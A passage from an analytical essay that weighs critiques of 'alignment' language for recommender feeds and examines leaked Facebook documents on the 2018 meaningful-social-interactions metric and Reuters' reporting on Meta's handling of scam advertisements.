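Dobbe and colleagues also explain how engineers can lose sight of politics without meaning to. Engineers often draw an imaginary boundary around part of a system so that they can analyse it mathematically. Dobbe and colleagues say that this lets a designer "decontextualize, depoliticize and ignore the history of a problem". With a feed, an engineer might draw the boundary around the posts, the model and the users' responses. The analysis would then leave out the advertisers and the owner, even if nobody denied that they matter.

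But calling something a hard choice can be too kind to an operator. The town's choice between family and council news is hard because both are worth having. If a company knew its feed was making teenagers ill and kept it unchanged to protect its growth, most people wouldn't think the growth mattered as much as the teenagers' health.

The machine-learning researcher Jessica Dai worried about a different problem, which was who pays for alignment research. In The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023), she looked at how OpenAI and Anthropic were training their chatbots. A person or another AI system compared two answers and picked the more "helpful, harmless, and honest" one. The company then trained a second model to predict these choices and used its predictions to improve the chatbot. Dai pointed out that this is also a very good way to make something customers will buy, and compared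 it to a focus group. She suspected that commercial pressure was steering researchers towards problems whose solutions sell. It is easier, for example, to average people's opinions than to deal properly with their disagreements.

Dai believed that most people at OpenAI were sincere and that the research problems were real, and she accepted that a company might make money and prevent harm at once. But she argued that an organization's aims differ from those of the people who work there.

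However, Dai's evidence is mostly that the main research methods happen to be good for business, and they could also be good for the public. YouTube's move away from clicks in 2012 helped the company and spared viewers a lot of misleading thumbnails. A better test would be whether companies pay for research that would benefit the public at their expense, and whether they act on the results. Dai applies her argument to online platforms only in passing, saying that revenue shapes their moderation policies and keeps those policies to a bare minimum.

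A Marxist can argue that a small number of companies and governments already control the development of AI, while the people who label or supply the training data have almost no say. The question is then who ought to have control, which is a political question. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter that instead described an out-of-control race between AI companies and called for a six-month pause. On the Marxist account, this view wrongly assumes that AI has a will of its own, that nobody is steering its development, and that better algorithms and better moral philosophy can fix the problem.

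This is easier to accept for a feed than for AI as a whole, because a feed has no plans of its own and somebody at the company can change its weights. Even so, as Narayanan argued, controlling the objective doesn't mean controlling all of its effects. Whether owners can control AI systems that act for long periods without supervision is a separate factual question, and the fact that these systems have owners doesn't answer it.

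None of these critics writes mainly about recommender systems. Docherty and Biega discuss the measures that platforms use, but they cover search engines and games as well as social media. The others write about AI in general or about chatbots, so anyone who applies their arguments to a feed may rely on a claim that none of them has defended.

### The argument in four steps

Applied to recommender systems, the critics' argument goes roughly as follows:

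1. Operators choose engagement knowingly, because it pays.
2. Calling the objective "misspecified" suggests that the operator and the public shared a goal and the software missed it.
3. The remedy is then a better objective, and the people who would build it are engineers whom the operator employs.
4. Ownership, advertising and market power drop out of the discussion.

The argument combines claims about what companies knew, what the word "misaligned" implies, who does the research and what happens to public debate. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence, and someone can accept one and doubt the rest.

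Critics claim that operators choose engagement knowingly. An operator nearly always knows that it is maximizing engagement, because its own staff choose the weights, but it may not know that this is harming anyone. YouTube, for example, knowingly maximized clicks in 2011 but didn't want the clickbait that resulted. The serious accusation is that an operator knew about the harm, had a workable remedy and turned it down. The critics argue mainly from companies' incentives, which make this accusation plausible for any feed that sells advertising but don't prove it for a particular one. Proof would have to come from records of what staff measured and what managers decided.

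The complaint about wording is partly right. "Misspecified" implies that somebody meant to specify something else, which is false when an operator wanted revenue and got it. The word "we" can cause more confusion than "misspecified" does. The Gradient essay quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined alignment as making sure AI systems "we build" do what the people building them want. Dai argues that in practice "we" are private companies. By Bostrom's definition, a feed that makes money for its owner could be perfectly aligned even if it damages its users' sleep.

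The sentence "we gave the feed the wrong goal" can be rewritten as "the company gave the feed a goal that raises its revenue and deprives teenagers of sleep". The new sentence is just as technical and more informative, because it identifies who chose the goal, who gains and who loses. The fault in the wording is therefore easy to correct. The critics would need further evidence to show that people who read the vaguer sentence conclude that the company meant well.

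The claim about remedies is weaker, because a technical diagnosis doesn't have to leave the repair to the operator. If an inspector reports that the safety valve on a landlord's boiler opens too late, a court can use that finding against the landlord. A regulator who wants to restrict a feed needs to know what it maximizes. Several of the alignment writers discussed earlier wanted regulation or some way to charge companies for the harm they cause, so their diagnosis didn't lead them to leave everything to engineers. The remedy that Docherty and Biega object to most, self-control, leaves the work to users rather than engineers.

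The claim about who does the research is stronger, although the problem is access more than loyalty. Only the operator can change a feed for millions of people and observe the effects. Dobbe and colleagues point out that a small number of technology companies now hold much of the research, software and computing infrastructure that AI depends on. They add that developers are themselves subject to other people's power.

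But people don't always write what their employers or funders would like. Docherty was working at Microsoft Research when he criticized how technology companies talk about well-being. Gilbert had funding from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley, when he helped write a critique of Russell's principles. These are only two cases, and both papers are academic work that didn't require any product changes. To show that employment limits what researchers study, critics could compare research topics inside and outside the companies, or find projects that a company stopped.

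The largest claim is that this description removes ownership, advertising and market power from the discussion. Anyone can check the research papers for these subjects, and the papers differ. The repair process that Stray and colleagues described in 2021 does not include a decision about lost revenue, while the Brookings essay on Twitter starts with how media companies make money. It is much harder for outsiders to find out whether these subjects disappear from discussions inside companies.

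The effect on public opinion and law matters most politically, but the critics offer the least evidence for it. Docherty and Biega say that recent government initiatives in the United States, Britain and the European Union reflect the same focus on how individuals use technology. If they are right, officials and companies have been thinking along similar lines, but this doesn't show that the researchers' language persuaded the officials, who could have taken the idea from addiction medicine or from worried parents. None of the critics, including Dobbe and colleagues and Dai, measures any effect on voters or legislators. They infer what people will overlook from what a description leaves out. But people can fill in much of what is missing, since many already know, for example, that Facebook sells advertisements.

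Researchers could test this argument by giving two groups of people the same account of a harmful feed, telling one group that its objective was "misspecified" and the other that the company chose the objective because it was profitable. They could then ask both groups whom they blame and whether they would support a new law. Historians of policy could also trace phrases from research papers into official reports and draft bills. James Ferguson argued that development planners in Lesotho had produced political effects while describing their work in technical terms, and he could point to a road and a larger government presence in the district. The critics of alignment discussed here don't identify an effect nearly as concrete.

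### Can alignment include politics?

Some writers on alignment reply that politics has always been part of the subject. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) begins with a point shared with science and technology studies, that no large technology is neutral, because it makes some outcomes more likely and others less. It then considers aligning AI systems with people's instructions, intentions or preferences, any of which may be misinformed, irrational or unethical.

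Gabriel and Ghazavi say that most technical work on alignment has imagined one person directing one machine. They argue that a system that affects millions of people needs what they call social value alignment, meaning that it follows principles those people widely endorse. The people affected hold different reasonable views about morality, and evidence and argument are unlikely to win them all over to a single theory. So these people have to agree on principles together, unless some of them are going to impose their views on the rest. Gabriel and Ghazavi therefore conclude that alignment "necessarily has a social and political dimension".

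They also accept that the many lists of AI principles that companies and public bodies have published don't represent everyone who will live with the results. They think the people affected have a right to take part in the discussion and may know things that the experts don't.

This is a good answer to anyone who claims that alignment must exclude politics. It is closer to a concession than a defence of the technical alignment research done by 2021, since Gabriel and Ghazavi say that most of that work had paid less attention to society as a whole. The politics they describe is also mostly about disagreement over values, but people who agree completely about values can still have conflicting interests. Suppose a company, its teenage users and their parents all agree that teenagers need sleep and that the feed should stop at midnight. The company would still lose the advertising revenue it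 earns after midnight, and a principle in favour of sleep doesn't settle whether the company has to bear that loss. Gabriel and Ghazavi say little about ownership, advertising or market power, the subjects the critics most want to discuss.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, goes further, arguing that alignment is fundamentally a question of governance. He starts from the economics of delegation between a principal and an agent. In the idealized economic model, an employer who can see everything a selfish employee does can write a contract that makes the employee do the job properly. Trouble comes when the employee knows things that the employer doesn't. LaCroix carries this over to AI. He says that an alignment problem can arise whenever a person delegates a task to an AI system and either the system's objective differs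 from the person's true aim or the two have unequal information. He describes three dimensions, or axes, along which alignment can fail:

- **Objectives:** how well the system's formal objective captures what the principal really wants.
- **Information:** how far people can observe, understand and check what the system does.
- **Principals:** whose interests count when people want different things.

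His main example is software that predicts where crime will happen. Nobody can measure all crime directly, so the software learns from past arrests. But arrests partly reflect where the police have patrolled, so the software sends them back to the same neighbourhoods. The police then make more arrests there, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction. Arrests are a bad proxy for crime, which is a failure of objectives. The police, the developers and the residents also have unequal information about the system, and the residents have the least power to correct it.

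The axes separate several faults in feeds that the word "misaligned" tends to group together. YouTube's reliance on clicks was a failure of objectives. X created a problem of information when it published its ranking code without the weights. A feed that perfectly serves its owner's interest in revenue but harms its users fails on the principals axis. LaCroix mentions algorithms that optimize for corporate profit at the expense of public welfare.

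He proposes political remedies as well as technical ones. Regulators, review boards and liability rules can limit which objectives a company may pursue. Audits and incident reports can spread information that would otherwise stay with the developers. Public consultation and representation can give the people affected a say in whose interests count. He says these measures complement technical work, but that engineering alone can't settle whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs.

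LaCroix concedes most of the critics' case while keeping the word "alignment". He agrees that power determines whose values count in practice, and he traces secrecy to how organizations work as well as to the complexity of the software. He also addresses the complaint about wording by treating a system as aligned or misaligned only relative to a particular principal. A critic who accepted all this might still object to using one term for both an engineer's mistake and an owner's deliberate choice, but that would be a much smaller disagreement than whether alignment researchers ignore politics.

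LaCroix's scheme fits recommender systems less well in how it divides principals into "shareholders" and "stakeholders". He uses "shareholders" in an unusual sense, to mean everyone directly involved in creating, deploying or profiting from a system, including companies, developers, regulators and end users. Stakeholders are the people whom the system affects, and the two groups can overlap. In predictive policing, this division puts the police and the software developers on one side and most of the residents on the other, which captures the main conflict. With a feed, the main conflict is often between the company and its users, and his definition makes both of them shareholders. Anyone using his axes to investigate a feed would need to separate the two.

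LaCroix also argues that when the aims are complex enough, nobody can measure how misaligned a system is, even in principle. Measuring this would require an exact statement of the true aim, and anyone who had that could use it to build a better objective. This is a reasonable warning against scores that claim to sum up a system's alignment, but operators could also use it to argue that no regulator can show that their feeds are misaligned. A regulator can avoid that dispute by measuring a defined harm, such as lost sleep, instead of scoring the whole feed. LaCroix says that when certainty is impossible, decisions about using a system have to weigh its likely harms and benefits. With most feeds, the operator does that weighing first, and it loses revenue if the answer is to change the ranking.

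## Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

Outsiders can rarely see how an operator weighs a harm against lost user activity. Facebook is an exception because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of its internal documents in 2021. Congress received redacted copies, which news organizations then reviewed, according to WHYY's *The Facebook Papers*. Many of the documents concern a January 2018 change to Facebook's main feed, the News Feed. They record what staff learned about the change's effects, which fixes they proposed and, in a few cases, why managers rejected them.

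### Two reasons for the change

On 11 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and businesses. He changed the product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact. He cited research suggesting that contact with others was better for well-being than passively watching videos. He presented the change as a sacrifice, predicting that people would spend less time on Facebook and that some measures of engagement would fall.

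Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the software would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends, such as requests for advice or travel tips, and move those posts up. He also promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. So Facebook already knew that a comment could be a poor sign of a meaningful conversation.

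The company had a second reason, which it publicized less. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported that comments, likes and reshares all declined through 2017. People had been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that users might eventually stop coming. A data scientist later wrote that the company "never really figured out why metrics declined", although its teams suspected that professional video was part of the problem. Showing less video therefore appealed to Facebook for both reasons.

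Zuckerberg was partly open about the commercial side. GBH (2018) reported that three weeks after the announcement, he wrote that time spent interacting was more profitable than passive watching, because people will put up with advertisements to see something they care about. According to DW, executives told investors that the changes might not hurt the business much even in the short term. Zuckerberg also said that users were spending about 50 million fewer hours a day on Facebook, but that drop came in late 2017, before the January change.

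Well-being and profit don't have to conflict. In an internal training video, an employee said that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and also a business reason, because people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. If so, a feed that harmed its users would be a mistake by the company's own standards, as YouTube's click metric was.

### How staff chose the weights

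Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff built the first version in little more than a month at the end of 2017, as Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reported for CNN from an internal note. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also studied experiments that had given some posts a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving each kind of response. For the first half of 2018 they settled on these values:

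| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give somewhat different values for replies to events. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A six-word insult and a six-word condolence therefore scored the same. Between strangers, each was worth 9 points, while a like was worth 0.3.

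These weights were meant both to reward interactions that people found meaningful and to get people posting again. The surveys didn't always support them. People cared more about whom they were interacting with than about the kind of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added earned the full 30 points. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, told CNN that Facebook's research looked quite limited, because the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. In *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent interaction. The meaningful ones had some emotional, informational or practical effect, which is hard to infer from the length of a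 comment.

The adjustment for closeness is some evidence that Facebook meant what it said about friends and family. If users engaged more with posts from friends, the model's predictions would already reflect this. Arvind Narayanan argues in his Knight First Amendment Institute guide that adding a bonus by hand looks like an attempt to override engagement, giving up some activity now in the hope that users will be more satisfied later. Facebook could quickly measure the lost activity but had no good way to measure the improvement in satisfaction.

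Facebook's spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. She said that Facebook had done a lot of research and tested three versions on some of its users before launch. One employee did warn that favouring "controversial" posts might inadvertently let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague answered, "It's possible." At least one person therefore foresaw the risk, but this is weak evidence that the company expected the harm.

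### What happened after the launch

The change did much of what the business needed. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, while total time on the platform fell. According to a later internal note described by Metz, MSI raised daily use, revenue and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds during 2018. Both accounts could be right about time, since people can spend longer in the feed and less time on Facebook overall. But if revenue rose, the sacrifice Zuckerberg had announced cost the company little money.

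The results for users were mixed. Facebook's researchers found that material shared by close connections was more trustworthy and that people found it more meaningful. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Hagey and Horwitz report that the effects of rewarding comments and reshares outweighed the benefits of seeing more from friends.

Publishers also noticed that the change rewarded divisive posts. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care struggled to get noticed. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad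 content or underperform".

BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, so Peretti had a reason to complain. Facebook's researchers looked into his complaint, and in November 2018 one of them found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. The pattern also held for 13 other popular publishers and websites. The researcher warned in a memo that some publishers would exploit this at their readers' expense, and wrote that the financial incentives Facebook's algorithms created did not appear "aligned with our mission". The researcher thus used the same word as alignment researchers, but treated financial incentives as central to the problem. The memo also compared the feed to fast food, whose short-term value wasn't worth the long-term harm.

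Political parties complained too. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain felt trapped in negative campaigning. They said they tried not to attack opponents harshly, but "you use what works". Some European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

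These reports don't prove that MSI made politics angrier. A party that has turned nasty may prefer to blame Facebook, and Spain was in the middle of a bitter dispute over Catalan independence. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone responded that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The effect on the balance between parties is also uncertain. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, believed Facebook intended the change to reduce the spread of conservative videos. But Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study which found that the change may have doubled the shares of posts by local Republican parties relative to Democratic ones in early 2019. The researchers said it was difficult to establish the cause. There is stronger evidence that parties and publishers believed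 Facebook was rewarding hostility and changed their posts accordingly.

If Facebook's aim was the one Zuckerberg gave in public, friendly contact that was good for people, MSI looks like a specification error at launch, because the metric also rewarded quarrels. It did better on the less public aim of stopping the fall in activity. Facebook then chose to keep the weights after several warnings. By the end of 2018 it had a publisher's complaint, its own user surveys and a researcher's analysis, and the parties' complaints followed within a few months.

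### The "angry" reaction

The best-known weight was the one given to the "angry" emoji. In 2017 Facebook began counting every emoji reaction as five likes, on the theory that people who took the extra step of choosing an emoji felt more strongly. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, traced the weight through the leaked documents for the Washington Post. In public, Facebook had said that it counted reactions only "a little more than likes". Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the angry face for posts they disliked, although this would make Facebook show similar posts more often.

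In 2018 Facebook reduced the weight of each emoji reaction to four likes. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and on low-quality or toxic political posts. That April the company introduced a way to demote posts that drew disproportionate anger, though it isn't clear from the documents where staff used it or how well it worked. In July some employees proposed making several emojis worth no more than a like, or nothing. Another proposal later that year would have kept "love" and "sad" at four likes because they seemed safer.

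Managers rejected the worldwide version at the last minute. An employee later explained that "the voice of caution" had won, and that Facebook would not try to distinguish between reactions, and so between emotions. When staff argued about this beforehand, one called anger a "core human emotion", and another thought that posts provoking anger might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Narayanan says more generally that Facebook's engineers wanted the ranking to be neutral between kinds of content and preferred to base decisions on data. The recorded reason for the refusal was not profit, although a neutral rule still favours posters who have learned how to provoke people.

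In 2020 further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to 1.5 likes, and in September it reduced "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Staff had consulted the communications department about whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable", according to a July planning document, so the company's reputation played some part. After the final cut, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't change.

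Facebook could have fixed the weight on angry reactions without losing activity, so the weight was a specification error. Facebook left it in place for more than a year after learning about the problem. As far as the documents show, this was mainly because managers were reluctant to judge between emotions. Better measurement eventually solved the problem, as the technical account would predict.

This weight's effect is also easy to exaggerate, because it promoted far more affection than anger overall. A commentary from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, pointed out that people chose "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". One document from 2020 lists 429 million angry reactions and 11 billion loves a week, which at five points each comes to about 2 billion points for anger and 55 billion for love. But angry reactions were concentrated on the posts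 that worried Facebook's researchers, so the weight could do more damage there than you would expect from the totals.

### The repairs that cost activity

Reshares posed a harder problem. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", in which the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the person who wrote the original post. Researchers then focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that gave a post extra points if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. In early tests on political and health posts, weakening this part reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. It was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

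Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. Hagey and Horwitz quote the memo she wrote for colleagues in April 2020, after the meeting. She said Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but didn't think the company could "go broad" with it. She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This is the strongest evidence for the critics' account. Staff had identified a cause, tested a remedy and taken it to Zuckerberg, who could approve it but would do so only if it didn't reduce interactions by much. However, the memo is Stepanov's summary of what Zuckerberg said, and the reporting doesn't include how much the change would have reduced interactions or how much harm it would have prevented. Facebook had also accepted the change for politics and health, probably the subjects where false posts mattered most.

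MSI was supposed to measure meaningful contact between people, but it also gave points for each insult of reasonable length. If strangers stopped insulting each other under a post, MSI would fall. Judging repairs by the score that caused the problem therefore makes a successful repair look like a loss. Zuckerberg could say that he was protecting something good, but that defence relies on the disputed metric, and by 2020 Facebook's researchers had given the company good reasons to doubt that all the lost interactions would be meaningful.

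Facebook could act faster when MSI reduced use of its own product. In April 2018, three months after the launch, staff found that the metric was reducing the number of daily Facebook users on Android phones in India. By the end of September, the company had identified 11 countries where it relied on a mixture of MSI and more video, according to Metz. Zuckerberg had justified the original change partly by saying that passive video was worse for well-being. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because a company can count daily users much more easily than it can measure damage to political debate. But it suggests that Facebook was willing to compromise on the change's stated purpose when daily use was at risk.

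Other fixes had similar limits. Narayanan describes a model that Facebook trained to recognize posts that users considered "bad for the world". The first version reduced objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook used a weaker version. Facebook had also given live video a weight of up to 600 to encourage people to broadcast, and staff blamed that weight for helping several poor-quality videos spread extremely fast. Facebook capped it at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

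Some failures were ordinary engineering mistakes. Facebook could halve the ranking score of a post it judged harmful. A typical score was a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion. Posts with scores that high stayed at the top of the feed even after the cut. This fault weakened Facebook's own safety work, and nobody seems to have wanted it.

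In 2020 Facebook cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan thinks this may have rewarded posts that provoked comments even more, although he says that nobody outside Facebook can know without further documents. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering responsible for ranking, said that people will exploit any optimization and that Facebook employed a team to find and limit such abuse. In August 2021, nearly three years after the memo about negative comments, Facebook announced wider tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects like politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

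### Evidence about motive

The documents show that Facebook wanted to stop the decline in activity and let concern about activity limit some of its fixes, but not that anyone wanted to make people angry. James Barnes, a former employee who left in 2019, said that Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together, but that the platform had become too complicated for the company to foresee how the change might backfire.

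Kantrowitz (2021), in *Docs*, reported from leaked papers that Facebook turned off ranking for 0.05% of users in February 2018. Engagement dropped, but people saw more advertisements. A company interested only in that month's advertising would have been tempted to leave ranking off. Facebook kept its ranking anyway, which makes sense if managers saw engagement as a sign of whether people would still be using Facebook years later. That motive is still commercial, but it depends on a forecast about users, which can be wrong.

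Facebook employees disagreed about ranking. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?" Its author answered "Probably", adding that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous at Facebook". The author argued that ranking encourages people to add friends they barely know, since they will seldom see those friends' posts. As a result, the author said, people share less about their own lives, and bad content can travel further. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. Quoting only the presentation could make it sound like the company's settled view, and quoting a single memo about MSI can mislead in the same way.

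Haugen's documents are a selection, and journalists published only some of them. Gizmodo left two parts of a series of notes on the MSI metric out of its published collection because they contained sensitive information about the company. People who worry about a product also write more memos about its faults than people who are satisfied with it, so the number of warnings doesn't show how common each view was. The documents are therefore better evidence of recorded decisions than of the reasons for them. Other employees' opinions wouldn't change the decision Stepanov reported in her memo, but Zuckerberg may have given other reasons in conversations that nobody wrote down. Narayanan found few documents in the collection from after mid-2020, so it provides little evidence of whether Facebook later accepted a real loss of activity to reduce a harm.

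## Meta's advertising revenue and the handling of scam advertisements

Frances Haugen's documents show managers weighing harms against lost interactions, which earn money only indirectly. Reuters later reviewed other internal documents, in which staff at Meta (formerly Facebook, Inc.) estimated in dollars what it would cost to act against scam advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Almost all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, so if advertising incentives drive the harms of these systems, the effect should be visible in these documents.

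### How an advertisement wins its place

When a space for an advertisement opens up in somebody's feed, Meta holds an automatic auction for it. Each advertiser bids an amount for the result it wants, such as a click or a sale. As Meta's *Bidding overview* explains to developers, the system combines the bid with the probability of getting that result, which gives an "effective bid". Quality counts as well. According to Marin Software's *How to structure for scale on Facebook*, a guide for advertisers, the quality measure draws on feedback from viewers, such as hiding the advertisement, and on signs of low-quality content. Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?* gives a simple version of the formula:

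total value = (bid × probability of the result) + quality

Some guides multiply by quality instead of adding it, so this is only an approximation. Suppose a shoe shop and a fake investment scheme compete for one space, with invented figures:

| Advertisement | Bid per result | Probability | Bid × probability | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop | $20 | 1% | 0.20 | +0.05 | 0.25 |
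| Investment scheme, ordinary user | $60 | 0.5% | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Investment scheme, user who has clicked on similar advertisements | $60 | 1% | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.58 |

The scheme beats the shop because it bids three times as much, even though an ordinary user is half as likely to respond to it and the system marks it down for quality. Fraudsters can often afford to bid more because they don't have to supply any shoes. The scheme wins far more easily when the user has clicked on such advertisements before, and all of this can happen without anyone at Meta intending it.

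Meta's ad auction ranks ads partly by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the probability that the viewer takes the action the advertiser wants. That product is roughly what Meta stands to earn, so revenue is part of the ranking objective, whereas the formula that orders posts in a feed has no term for money. Harm to the viewer can affect which ads are shown only through the quality term or through rules about who may bid.

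### What the documents contain

Jeff Horwitz, who had co-written the Wall Street Journal's account of Facebook's 2018 change, reported the main findings in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes the full text of his articles, one of which he wrote with Tham. The internal Meta documents date from 2021 to 2025 and come from the company's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions, according to Gulf Times' reprint of the first article, *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*.

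Late in 2024, Meta's staff projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. They also estimated that the company was showing 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which had clear signs of fraud. They put the revenue from these at about $7 billion a year.

Meta banned advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain they were committing fraud, so an advertiser rated 90% likely to be a fraudster could keep advertising. A small advertiser needed at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 without being blocked.

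In 2024, Meta introduced "penalty bids", which make suspects below the threshold pay more to win an auction. Suppose Meta counted only half of the investment scheme's bid. The scheme's total would fall to 0.13 for an ordinary user, and the shoe shop would win, but for the user who had clicked on similar advertisements, the scheme would still total 0.28 and win. Such a penalty could therefore reduce the number of scam advertisements while a larger share of the remaining ones went to the people most likely to fall for them. Reuters didn't report whether that happened, but did report that Meta's personalization tended to show more scams to people who clicked on them. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said that tests after the change found fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue. If so, Meta wasn't using the penalty simply to make more money from fraudsters.

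According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers had to avoid actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million. This is the most important figure for the argument about motive. The manager in charge told staff to be cautious and wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Outsiders can't settle this without the document, and plaintiffs who repeat the allegation in lawsuits have not yet proved it.

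The $135 million limit is also a weaker guide to how many scams Meta tolerated than it seems. It equals about 4% of the $3.5 billion that, according to another document, Meta earned every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk. But when Meta removes an advertisement, the next advertiser in the auction takes the space and pays for it. In the invented example, removing the investment scheme would give its space to the shoe shop, so Meta would lose only the difference between the two payments. A team could then remove far more than $135 million of fraud before reaching the limit. Meta also aimed to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a much bigger change than the 0.15% limit. Either the limit covered only part of the work, or managers expected other advertisers to replace most of the money.

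### Why this is hard to call a specification error

The limit on enforcement, if Meta applied it, was defined in terms of revenue and protected revenue, so it worked as Meta intended. It applied after the software had already identified an advertiser as suspicious. Better detection would have let the team stop more fraud for the same loss of revenue, but it wouldn't have removed the limit, because the limit didn't result from a failure to detect fraud.

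Meta's best defence is that fraud detection makes mistakes. Blocking an honest shop can seriously hurt its business, and any company that screens advertisers has to decide how many such errors to accept. The manager's note did say that the allowance included harmless advertisements blocked by accident. But a company worried only about honest advertisers would limit how many of them it wrongly blocked. A limit on lost revenue also counts money from real fraudsters, so once the team has used up the allowance, it has to leave the next fraudster alone even if it is sure of the fraud.

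Meta also says that scams are bad for its business because neither users nor legitimate advertisers want them. If so, tolerating them might be a mistake by the company's own long-term standards, as clickbait was for YouTube. The documents suggest that staff had concluded otherwise, at least for the near future. They expected fines of up to $1 billion, and in November 2024 they wrote that revenue from the riskiest scam advertisements almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement". The documents also record a decision by Meta's leaders to act only when regulation was imminent, although Stone denied that this was company policy. Even if the staff misjudged what was good for Meta, their forecast about fines and revenue was a business judgement.

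Meta's handling of advertisers in China fits this reading better than the limit does, because Meta had tried a remedy there and it had worked. Chinese businesses spent more than $18 billion with Meta in 2024 to advertise to people abroad. Staff calculated that about 19% of this came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Then, after what one document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

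Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. Reuters couldn't find out exactly what Zuckerberg did. Still, when an employee asked in May 2025 whether Meta would punish large Chinese partners whose accounts ran banned advertisements, a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". This links the decision to revenue more directly than anything in the reporting on Facebook's interactions metric, where managers were protecting user activity. But this is one employee's explanation, and Stone said that Meta later removed many dozens of accounts.

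Stone called the documents "a selective view" of Meta's work and the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said that Meta had later found the true share to be lower, because the estimate included many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give the new figure. He also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. This could mean that people were seeing fewer scams or that they had stopped reporting them. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

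### What regulators, courts and Meta have done since

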